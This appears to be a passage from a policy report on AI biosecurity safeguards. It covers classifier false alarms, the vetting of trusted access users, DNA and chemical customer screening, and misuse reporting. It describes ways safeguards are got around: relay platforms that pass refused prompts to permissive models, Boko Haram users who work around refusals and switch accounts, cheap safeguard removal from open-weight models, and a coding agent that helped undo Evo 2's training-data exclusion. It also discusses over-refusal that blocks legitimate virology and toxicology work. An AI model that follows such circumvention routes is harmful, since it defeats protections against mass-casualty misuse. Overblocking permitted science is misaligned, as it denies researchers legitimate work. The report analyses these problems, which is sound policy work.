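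Fable 5 continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To show how such a restriction can hinder useful research, Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers started from toxic components of snake venom. A classifier would have had trouble telling their early questions from a poisoner's. Anthropic's answer for professionals is trusted access (see "Checking users and buyers").

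The blocking also hinders outside evaluation. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to another model. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because Anthropic now required users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

### Ten million conversations

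Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose people have 10 million conversations about chemistry and biology with a model, and 100 are malicious. The classifier detects 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the accuracy is in the range that developers report.

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

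false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

share of alarms that are true = 95 / (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.19%

About one alarm in 527 is real. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would catch four more malicious conversations but hardly change that ratio. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would reduce false alarms to 5,000, and about one alarm in 54 would then be real.

Automatic blocking can still make sense when so many alarms are false. If one of those 95 conversations could have contributed to a mass poisoning, it may be worth diverting 50,000 harmless ones to a weaker model. But the same alarm would be a very poor reason to close an account or call the police, because the person who triggered it is almost certainly innocent. Those steps require further investigation (see "Detecting and reporting attempted misuse").

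Human review helps, but it is expensive. At five minutes per conversation, 50,000 alarms take about 4,200 hours to review. If the 10 million conversations were a month's traffic, the company would need nearly 30 full-time reviewers who knew enough chemistry or biology to understand them. Each would spend about 44 hours reading innocent conversations for every malicious one, and people lose concentration doing that kind of work. If the reviewers nevertheless recognised every real case and correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms, they would pass on 95 malicious conversations and 500 innocent ones.

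A low average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate among scientists. Suppose that 200,000 of the 10 million conversations come from professional virologists and toxicologists, and that half of the false alarms fall on them. The classifier would then block 25,000 of their conversations, or one in eight. A toxicologist who asked the model ten questions a day would be blocked at least once on most days, while the developer could correctly report a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The developer might dismiss complaints from a few specialists as unrepresentative, even though the safeguards affect their work most.

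### What a performance standard would have to fix

A performance standard for safeguards would let an assessor judge whether a classifier is good enough, which none of Anthropic's figures alone is enough to do. The standard would have to specify at least five things.

The test set has to be defined first, because any percentage measured depends on what the set contains. It should include hazardous requests, serious attempts to get past the safeguards, and harmless questions that resemble hazardous ones, such as a vet's question about anthrax. Part of the set has to stay secret so that developers can't train on it. SecureBio's BioTIER already has roughly the right form for biology, but chemistry needs its own questions.

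The second requirement is a minimum detection rate, probably higher for help with mass-casualty weapons than for milder hazards. The test has to include enough hazardous requests to measure that rate precisely. For example, it takes about 1,800 to show that a classifier catches 95% of them, give or take one percentage point.

The standard should pair a minimum detection rate with a maximum false-positive rate, since a system that blocked everything would detect every attack. It should require measuring the false-positive rate on harmless chemistry and biology conversations, with separate results for professional work. Confirming a low rate requires a large sample. Even if a classifier wrongly flagged nothing, evaluators would need to test about 6,000 harmless conversations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.05%.

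The standard also needs a rule for when to retest, because developers can change safeguards without releasing a new model, as Anthropic did in August. It would be sensible to retest after each significant change to the model or its safeguards, and otherwise every few months.

Finally, scientists need a way to appeal. The system would have to notify users when it blocks or diverts their requests, and someone with relevant expertise would have to respond by a deadline. Anthropic says that fallbacks are meant to be visible to the user, which would cover the notification. Successfully appealed requests could then be added to the test set as harmless examples.

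None of the best-known public documents fixes all five. The Frontier Model Forum says its taxonomy is not prescriptive and makes no claim about which combination of safeguards works best. NIST's AI 800-1 draft sets no passing score, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organizations manage AI work. MLCommons' AILuminate comes closer because it grades systems on a shared test, but a model that refused everything would do well on it. xAI's criterion of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions sets a numerical limit on hazardous outputs but not on refusals of ordinary science, and xAI chose it for itself.

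The limits would be somewhat arbitrary at first, and setting the limit on false positives too low could push a developer to weaken a filter it needs. Requiring developers to publish both rates on a shared test before anyone sets a limit would avoid most of that risk.

### Open-weight models

Classifiers on a company's server cannot block hazardous outputs from a model that people run on their own computers. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, said her team had tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the models' safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra said that researchers have done some work on safeguards that resist tampering, but that it is unclear whether such safeguards will ever work.

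That leaves filtering the training data as the most promising safeguard for an open-weight language model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which data filtering in language models withstood some hostile retraining and was more robust than safeguards added after training. The developer has to filter the data before releasing the model, and needs to test whether the filtering worked on a copy in which someone has deliberately tried to restore the removed knowledge.

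Few developers seem to test this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. These criteria are one team's proposal, and the developers had not agreed to them, but such a low count still suggests that thorough testing is rare.

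### Biological design tools and Evo 2

Design tools have fewer layers of safeguards available than chatbots do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, trained refusal and automatic monitoring were still only theoretical for them in 2025. Developers have instead controlled hosted services and filtered training data. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral genomes, gives examples of both. The public server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model with open weights, removed viral sequences and select agents from its training data.

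Evo 2 is the best-studied case. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes an open-weight model, trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, that can predict the effects of genetic changes and generate new sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data. This broad exclusion presumably also made the model less useful to people who study diseases of livestock and crops.

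The exclusion appeared to work at release. When people prompted Evo 2 for human viruses, it produced only random DNA rather than functional designs, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. Its predictions about such viruses were also poor.

Filtering has not proved durable. Wei and colleagues found that retraining could quickly restore some of the excluded capability, and that the model held some relevant information even without retraining. In some tests the model improved little, but on one measure the correlation between its predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. That brought it much closer to a comparable model trained without filtering, though neither predicted the results very well.

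In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black then asked whether this still takes an expert. Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, partly undid the exclusion in one weekend with the help of Anthropic's coding agent. The agent never refused or asked about the purpose. This was one attempt by one person, and the improvement on sequences held back for testing was not statistically significant. The lack of any refusal is more worrying than the improvement itself, because it suggests that safeguards built to detect dangerous biology can miss it when the request looks like ordinary programming. The three want chatbot developers' safety tests to cover altering and building biological tools.

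They consider the present risk from Evo 2 low even after such changes, because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks. But they worry that developers will protect more capable tools in the same way. Most developers don't seem to run biosecurity tests at all. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers ran them for fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases, although more than 100 researchers had endorsed such tests.

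### Whether to restrict release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report that looks for a path between open and closed models, points out that release is permanent, which is the case for restricting the most capable open models.

Openness also has benefits. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says that it gives access to startups, teachers and governments that would otherwise lack it, and lets independent researchers examine a model directly. Direct examination matters for safety, given the trouble that evaluators had with Fable 5. Guerra favours managed access over blanket prohibitions.

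People who agree about the danger of open-weight models can still disagree about releasing them. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* guesses, with great uncertainty, that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. It still judges the benefits to be larger, because open models would reduce the risk of humans losing control of more advanced AI later on, though its author would not actively campaign for release. Both the harm and the benefit are guesses, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the benefit.

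Withholding a model may mainly delay access to its capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum expects training to become cheaper, so others may eventually build equally capable models without safeguards. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, propose using the delay to prepare, through an embargo before release. The embargo would begin when testing found a specific capability, give outside experts access, and end when they had finished defined work, such as updating the software that screens DNA orders. The three writers think a June 2026 White House order, which allows 30 days for voluntary government access and designed that period for cybersecurity, would be a poor guide to how long an embargo should last in biology. They also warn that a company could use an embargo to protect its market position.

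For design tools, restricting data may work better than restricting models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while the public protein database it was trained on cost about $12 billion to build over decades. If new data on dangerous viruses is similarly hard to produce, controlling access to it would slow down everyone who wants to build a harmful tool, whether or not the software is restricted. Such controls can't protect data that is already public, and nobody knows how many dangerous capabilities require new data.

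A reasonable rule would leave most models open and restrict those that add substantially to what people can already download. To apply it, developers would have to test their models before release, including copies with the safeguards removed.

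## Checking users and buyers: AI access, DNA orders and chemical sales

The safeguards described so far judge a request mostly by its content, so a toxicologist and a poisoner who ask the same question get the same answer. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users answers or capabilities that it refuses to the general public. This kind of vetting is new to AI developers, but companies that make DNA to order have for years checked the customer as well as the sequence, and many chemical suppliers have checked who is buying and why. The chemical trade calls this "know your customer" (KYC), a term borrowed from banking.

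### How an organisation gets GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its family of life science models, in April 2026 as a preview for qualified business customers in the United States. It then extended the preview to other countries, as announced in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. The preview ended on September 11, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and eligible organisations anywhere can now apply for access.

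Individuals can't apply for their own access to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes one route for companies and institutions with an Enterprise or Business agreement and another for US university laboratories, which apply through their principal investigator. A paid subscription doesn't give access. A university email address doesn't either, because one approval doesn't cover every department or laboratory.

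The person applying must have authority to represent the organisation. After submitting OpenAI's *Request access* form, they go through a government ID check and supply basic business information. OpenAI then reviews whether the organisation has a life sciences or related mission, a credible use for the model and the ability to control access to it. The published criteria set no minimums, such as a number of publications or years in business. This leaves room for unusual organisations, but a rejected one may not know how close it came to qualifying.

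Much of OpenAI's vetting concerns how the applicant organisation is managed. The organisation needs channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. It must give access only to people with a defined need and withdraw it promptly when the need ends. In effect, OpenAI relies on the organisation to vet its own scientists, most of whom OpenAI will never check individually.

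Approval comes in two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. It uses the older Rosalind 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology, and only this tier includes GPT-Rosalind-6. An organisation needs another review to move from Discovery to Research. In both tiers, a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before activation, and individual users still need permission to use the model.

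Customers may use the model only for internal work and can't offer it to outsiders through their own products. Infobae reported that qualified people must also review GPT-Rosalind-6's output before it informs experiments, publications or important decisions. OpenAI looks for signs of misuse or work outside the approved purpose, and can ask for more information or limit or revoke access.

With version 5.5, OpenAI relied on vetting as the main safeguard. It trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still meant it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also chose not to run the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from its flagship models in real time. A vetting mistake would therefore have mattered more than it does with a public chatbot, which has several other safeguards.

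### What approval changes

GPT-Rosalind-6, which requires approval to use, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, so comparing their refusal rates gives an idea of how many more questions approved users can get answered. In the biological-risk test, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%, a difference of about a fifth of the questions.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8% of the test questions, according to Infobae. A customer who moved to version 6 would have met about five times as many refusals on them. OpenAI may have decided to rely less on vetting alone. Or version 6 may have kept more of Astra's caution because OpenAI did no additional training for it, whereas OpenAI gave version 5.5 extra training that included answering advanced biology questions. All the test questions concern risky knowledge, so the rates don't show how often a scientist would meet a refusal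 in ordinary work.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*. The same model can therefore serve approved organisations, the public and flagged users with different limits, and OpenAI does not have to build a new one each time it reclassifies a customer.

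### OpenAI's other routes

Organisations that don't need the most capable biology model can apply for wider use of OpenAI's ordinary ones. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limit a customer to legitimate research described in its application. Giving false information is a material breach. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

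Customers tick boxes to declare that they have the required governance controls, although OpenAI can ask for documents. Self-declaration is weak evidence, but a contract with a named organisation is easier to enforce than a usage policy against someone who gave a false name.

OpenAI's business verification applies only to non-government applicants. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work on biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefence. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI opened this route to selected US agencies and allied partners. One institution it named, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, plans to use the model in protein engineering, partly to characterise emerging biological threats.

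A government's identity is easy to confirm, but outsiders may find its purpose harder to judge because biodefence often involves studying the agents an attacker would use. The case for independent review of approved projects is therefore at least as strong for governments as for drug companies.

OpenAI also sponsors free access for defensive projects through its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which invites applications from small and mid-sized companies, universities and non-profits. The program gives priority to teams with a clear plan for sharing their results, which suits disease surveillance better than work with sensitive details.

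### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NTI

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program resembles OpenAI's tier for ordinary models. Claude Fable 5 still sends much professional biology work to a weaker model, so a virologist or toxicologist can hardly use it without the programme's adjusted safeguards.

Google DeepMind has tended to set access rules separately for each of its specialised biology tools. It released the code for AlphaFold 3 in November 2024, but gave the trained parameters only to academics who applied for them and agreed to non-commercial use. These conditions look more like protection of a business than biosecurity, because they would exclude even a careful biotechnology company and might admit a careless academic.

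The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed managed access for biological design tools. Developers would assess how much harm a tool could enable and require more of its users as the risk rises. Low-risk tools would stay open. Unlike a single programme for "life sciences", this approach would not require a student predicting the structure of a plant protein to prove the same things as a team redesigning viral proteins. However, it depends on developers being able to rate their tools' risk, and few run the tests needed to do so.

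Chemists have fewer options for AI access. GPT-Rosalind supports medicinal chemistry, but OpenAI designed its access programme for life science organisations. A firm that studies toxic industrial chemicals or mining explosives has no obvious programme to apply to.

### How DNA companies screen orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA run two checks. In sequence screening, software compares the order with databases of genes from regulated pathogens and toxins. Trained staff then review the matches, because dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with harmless relatives. In customer screening, the company confirms who is ordering. It also asks the minority of customers whose sequences raise a concern what the DNA is for and whether they can handle it safely.

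The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009, set out both checks in its Harmonized Screening Protocol, whose third version came out in 2024. Members also keep records for at least eight years. An old but often repeated estimate put their share of the world's gene synthesis capacity at about 80%. Membership is voluntary, and a company that skips the checks can save money and deliver faster.

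ISO 20688-2, also from 2024, turned part of this practice into a consensus standard. It mainly covers the production and quality of synthetic genes, but it includes requirements on biosecurity screening. An assessor can use it to check that a company screens its orders, but it is much less useful for judging how well the screening works.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva foundation that grew out of NTI's work, tries to make screening cheaper and more uniform. It gives away screening software called the Common Mechanism and helps write standards. Small suppliers benefit most, since they may be unable to afford their own databases and specialists.

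These checks have a mixed record. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with the FBI's knowledge, 36 of 38 companies filled orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI design makes screening harder, because a new protein can work like a known toxin without having a similar sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening software missed many such redesigned sequences until its makers updated it, and still missed some afterwards. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which receives GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's biodefence programme, is working on screening by function instead of sequence similarity.

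The future of the US framework for screening DNA orders has been uncertain since May 2025, when President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. The deadline passed in August, and there was no replacement at the end of 2025. Under the framework, which the Biden administration published in 2024, anyone spending federal life science funds would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders. The minimum length for screening would have dropped from 200 DNA letters to 50 in October 2026, but suppliers could not safely plan around a document that the government had promised to rewrite. Even in force, the framework would not have covered buyers who spend only private money.

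### The OPCW's guidelines for chemical sales

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention for its 193 member states. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026), dated December 2, reports that the OPCW launched its *Indicative Guidelines on Know Your Customer (KYC) in the Chemical Supply Chain* at the members' annual conference. The guidelines are meant to help companies spot risky customers and suspicious transactions before they supply a chemical that someone could divert to chemical weapons, drugs or explosives. The word "indicative" signals that following them is voluntary.

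OPCW (2017) already listed know-your-customer schemes among existing chemical security tools, alongside laws and industry codes. Large companies in rich countries often have one. OPCW's *Strengthening chemical security* (2025) explains that the new text is aimed especially at manufacturers, distributors and regulators in countries with fewer resources.

Experts agreed on the structure in Colombo in 2024 and developed the draft in Nairobi in February 2025, at a workshop with 15 participants from 13 countries. OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Review of the Indicative Guidelines* (2025) then invited member states to nominate reviewers. It accepted at most one per country, gave them two weeks, and scheduled an online workshop for December 15. The final title replaced the draft's "chemical industry" with "supply chain", which better fits a trade in which the last seller may be a distributor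 or a website.

This drafting process was open to every member state and drew on people who sell chemicals. AI developers have nothing similar for deciding who may use their models. But the OPCW's guidelines are too new to know whether suppliers will use them.

The EU's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors is binding and has some of the most precise customer rules in chemistry, although explosives get the least attention from AI developers. A business that sells a restricted precursor to another business must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use. It must keep this information for 18 months and report any suspicious transaction within 24 hours.

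### The three practices compared

The chemical column uses the EU regulation because it sets specific duties. The AI column uses OpenAI's published terms, including those for its ordinary models.

| | AI access (OpenAI) | DNA orders (IGSC protocol and ISO 20688-2) | Chemical sales (EU explosives precursors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID and business verification | Customer, institution and address | Proof of identity, company name and address |
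| Purpose | Every applicant describes it | Mainly when a sequence raises concern | The buyer states it at the time of sale |
| Red flags | Use outside the approved purpose, signs of weapons work, weak access controls | A match to a dangerous sequence, doubts about the customer | Unclear use, unusual quantities or payment, reluctance to give identity |
| Records | Customer keeps its application accurate; no retention period in the access terms | At least eight years for IGSC members | 18 months |
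| Refusal | OpenAI decides alone and can revoke access later | Supplier can decline the order and contact the authorities | Seller can refuse, and must report a suspicious transaction |
| Onward transfer | No access for outside users | Little control after delivery, unless the DNA comes under pathogen rules | Seller tells business buyers about the restrictions on resale |
| Audit | None by outsiders in the access terms | Possible against the ISO standard, but voluntary | National inspectors |

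The largest difference is in what the supplier approves. A DNA company approves one sequence, and a chemical seller approves one product in one quantity. OpenAI approves a customer, who may then ask thousands of questions that nobody could review beforehand. This is closer to granting a licence than to making a sale, so OpenAI has to use monitoring after approval for checks that a DNA company can make before it ships.

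### A start-up with no publications

Suppose six people start a company to engineer an enzyme that breaks down pesticide residues in soil. They have investors and a rented laboratory but have never published anything. They want to use GPT-Rosalind to help design the enzyme, order a synthetic gene for it, and buy a small amount of a toxic pesticide ingredient to test it on.

OpenAI's criteria don't mention publications, so the company is formally eligible. It can prove its identity and describe a plausible project with a public benefit. Good governance is harder to show. OpenAI's terms for its ordinary biology tier give separation of duties for privileged roles as an example of insider controls, but in a company of six the head of research may also be the system administrator. OpenAI could reasonably start the company in the Discovery tier. If rejected, the company can reapply, but OpenAI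 warns on its help page that this doesn't guarantee approval.

The DNA company looks at the sequence first. A gene for an enzyme from a common soil bacterium would probably match no sequence of concern, and the order could ship after a basic check of the customer. If the gene came from a regulated pathogen, staff would ask about the project, and a publication record would be one convenient sign of legitimacy. The founders could instead offer a laboratory lease, a letter from an investor or the name of the building's biosafety supervisor.

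A careful chemical supplier would want to know whether the company is registered, where it will store the ingredient and whether the quantity fits the stated use. Ordering a drum would not make sense for a laboratory test that needs a few grams. The supplier would care little about publications but a lot about the rented laboratory, because delivery to a flat would be a warning sign.

The founders would therefore submit much the same documents three times. Their lack of publications would hurt them most where a supplier has little other evidence about them. That is more likely with AI access, because there is no delivery address to inspect and no single item to examine.

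### Small and foreign laboratories

Vetting favours large institutions. A university has a compliance office to fill in the forms, and the reviewer has heard of it. OpenAI has lowered some barriers by opening GPT-Rosalind worldwide and sponsoring small companies, but its academic plan covers only US universities, so a laboratory in Nairobi has to qualify through an institutional agreement or a biodefence project.

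Developers can argue that they have no duty to offer everyone their most dangerous capabilities, and that excluded laboratories can still use the ordinary model. This is fair if the ordinary model is useful to those laboratories, but not if it refuses most virology questions from a small team studying a local outbreak. Suppliers could accept other evidence from such teams, such as a reference from an established laboratory or confirmation from a national biosafety authority. They could also explain why they reject applications, though OpenAI says its biodefence programme gets too many to give detailed feedback on those it doesn't approve.

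### Privacy

A drug company's questions to a model and its DNA orders can reveal what it plans to develop, and monitoring for misuse requires people or software to examine both. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default. But approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically turn on the option under which OpenAI keeps no data, and the academic plan does not automatically include the enterprise privacy arrangements.

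SecureDNA, a free DNA screening service, protects customers' privacy by using cryptography to compare an order with its database without learning the sequence. No equivalent is ready for long chatbot conversations, where the meaning depends on context. A sensible compromise there is to limit who can read flagged conversations and how long the company keeps them.

### Stolen accounts and resale

Someone who steals an approved scientist's password can use whatever the scientist was approved to use. OpenAI requires strict access controls, prompt removal of former users and, in its tier for ordinary models, notice within 24 hours. These measures limit how long a thief can use an account but may not prevent the theft. A thief using a stolen account at a DNA or chemical supplier still has to receive a parcel, but one using a stolen AI account gets answers immediately. Unusual activity therefore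 needs to trigger a new identity check during the session.

Physical goods are harder to track after the first sale. Vindobona's *UN Drug Control Board Sounds the Alarm* reports the board's finding that manufacturers of drug-making equipment usually document the initial sale well, but the equipment often can't be traced once owners resell it. The problem may be smaller for chemicals because, unlike a tablet press, they get used up. With AI models, there is no record of where the text goes after a user receives it. A ban on sharing access can stop a customer from reselling the model, but an approved scientist can email an answer to anyone.

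### Shopping between suppliers

A buyer whom one supplier refuses can try another. If each supplier independently catches a malicious buyer 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five suppliers fails is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The buyer succeeds about two times in three, although every supplier is fairly careful. (The numbers are invented, and real suppliers' failures would be partly related.) A single careless supplier would raise the buyer's chances further. Careless and even sanctioned chemical sellers are not hard to find. *The Storefront Loophole* (Latham, 2026) describes US-registered online marketplaces that carry advertisements from Chinese chemical companies that the US government has sanctioned or indicted, or whose websites it has seized. Open-weight models are the extreme case for AI, because no supplier vets users after the download.

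Suppliers could share their refusals. If the first refusal reached all the others, the malicious buyer's chance would fall back to about 20%. But sharing also spreads mistakes. If each supplier wrongly refuses an honest start-up 10% of the time, the chance that two suppliers both refuse it is 1% without sharing. With sharing, the first wrong refusal applies everywhere, so 10% of honest start-ups lose all access. A shared list would need a way to appeal and an expiry date. Suppliers should probably reserve it for evidence of fraud or malice, and should not add anyone because of an incomplete form.

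### Whether one supplier's approval counts with another

Approval by one company generally doesn't carry over to another. OpenAI's published terms give no weight to approval by another developer, and its own approvals barely carry over within the company. Discovery approval doesn't count for Research, and approval for a ChatGPT workspace doesn't cover a separate organisation account for software access. The IGSC protocol leaves each member to screen its own customers. The EU's regulation lets a seller rely on its own earlier check of a business customer for up to a year, if the new order is similar to the previous ones.

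Suppliers have good reasons to be cautious about relying on another company's approval of a customer. A DNA company that ships a dangerous order can't easily excuse itself by saying that a chatbot developer had approved the customer, because the developer was checking for different risks. Approval also goes out of date when staff leave or a project changes.

Suppliers can share checks of a customer's identity much more easily than judgments about its purpose. A trusted third party could confirm once that a company exists, that its laboratory is real and that a particular person may order for it. Each supplier would then only have to decide whether the request makes sense for that customer. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a narrower measure, a way for DNA suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. That would help to catch bad buyers,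 but a legitimate start-up would still have to prove itself separately to its AI provider, DNA supplier and chemical supplier.

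## Detecting and reporting attempted misuse

Vetting can't stop an approved scientist, or anyone with an ordinary account, from later asking a model for help with a weapon. Developers therefore keep monitoring users after granting access. When a classifier flags a conversation, someone has to work out whether the user meant harm, what to do about the account, and whether to tell anyone outside the company.

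### What follows a flag

Developers publish more about the steps they take than about how they make each decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind monitor account behaviour, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, and Dawn Bloxwich's team at Google DeepMind reviews and investigates suspicious activity. Reviewers usually need to see more than the flagged message. A question about how a virus spreads is unremarkable from an account used for vaccine work, but more worrying if the user has also asked how to order supplies under a false name.

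If the evidence supports the suspicion, the developer can close or limit the account. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned some users and restricted other suspicious accounts to older, weaker models. A ban ends the model's help immediately, but it also alerts the user, who may return under another name. Investigators can keep watching a restricted account, but its user still gets some help.

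The developer also has to keep the evidence. Anthropic has told users it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. US authorities can require communications and cloud services to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they seek a court order, but only if they know the account exists.

The last step is to correct the safeguard. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its protections. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends preparing for all of these steps with written procedures, rehearsals and established contacts outside the company. It would also make sense to run a corrected classifier over older conversations, because other users may have found the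 same gap.

### When developers tell the authorities

Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which gives outsiders no way to predict or check its decisions. OpenAI has been more specific, saying in August 2025 that its reviewers may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

A shooting in Canada exposed a weakness in requiring a credible and imminent plan before telling the police. OpenAI had banned a user in 2025 over conversations about violence but did not tell the police, because it saw no such plan. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said afterwards that it would refer such a case to the police under its revised rules.

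Requiring that a danger be imminent works even less well for biological weapons, which could take months or years to prepare. By the time the danger was imminent, an attacker would probably have finished the stages that a model can help with. But if developers dropped the requirement, they would report many innocent virologists to the police. A better criterion for these domains might weigh the possible harm against the evidence of intent and any sign that the user is acquiring materials. Developers could publish such a criterion without revealing what their classifiers detect.

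### Documented cases

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it couldn't "assert that they intended harm", according to the CBS News article *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

In the bird flu case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The planned research concerned how the virus adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reported that classifiers kept the researcher away from the more capable models, and that the weaker ones mostly helped with study design and data analysis. The classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them to, but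 the researcher still got weeks of help. Anthropic estimated that the weaker models provided only limited uplift.

In another case, a classifier blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request had come through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and automatically passed refused prompts to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator later regained access with new identities.

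Claude's refusal may therefore only have redirected the request. Anthropic could see that it had blocked the prompt, but any answer came from another company's model.

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reported that both main factions had used AI to refine explosive devices, repair weapons and plan attacks. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. One former member said AI's suggestions had made the group's bombs more powerful.

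Specialist units in the factions ran the accounts. Fighters passed questions up to these units, which sent back the answers. When a model refused, trained users worked around it, asked outside trainers for help or switched accounts. Companies evidently blocked some accounts, but this did not stop the group.

The study relies on what former members remembered and chose to tell, and it did not test whether their methods would work against the latest safeguards. It also does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks. It is still better evidence of real misuse than most laboratory studies can offer. An article in TIME argues that someone exploring AI for a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a biological one. That is speculative, although some of Juelich's interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons.

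In May 2025, a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. A US federal complaint the next month cited records from an AI chat application showing that the bomber had apparently looked for information about powerful explosives. It is not publicly known how much the answers helped, or whether the provider had noticed anything before the attack.

### RAND's argument for combining signals

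In August 2026, RAND (2026) proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and a fourth would expand screening of biological materials and their buyers. Three more (early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response) are meant to deter attackers by making an attack less likely to succeed or go unpunished. The last two are real-time monitoring of AI model use and the sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

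RAND argues for detection because restricting access to materials or information has limits. Restrictions may stop a lone individual, but a well-funded group can often find another route and may spread its activity across providers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the argument that someone who tries several models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors leaves signals that look ambiguous individually but form a pattern together.

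An invented example shows how powerful this could be. Suppose a million people are customers of the same AI developer, DNA company and chemical supplier, and ten of them are malicious. Each supplier flags 80% of the malicious customers and 1% of the honest ones. Any one supplier's list then contains 8 malicious people and about 10,000 honest ones. If the flags are independent, the number of people on all three lists is:

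malicious = 10 × 0.8³ ≈ 5

honest = 999,990 × 0.01³ ≈ 1

An investigator could easily look into six people. But the flags on honest customers would not be independent, because a virologist who asks a chatbot about a dangerous virus is also more likely to order unusual DNA and buy laboratory materials. If an honest customer flagged by one supplier has a 40% chance of being flagged by each of the other two, the combined list contains about 1,600 honest people (10,000 × 0.4 × 0.4) and the same five malicious ones.

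Combining signals helps in both versions, but whether the pattern becomes clear, as RAND claims, depends on which signals the suppliers combine. The most useful signals would be actions that honest scientists rarely take, such as returning under a new identity after a refusal or giving different suppliers contradictory accounts of the same project. Evidence that someone works on dangerous pathogens adds much less, because thousands of people do.

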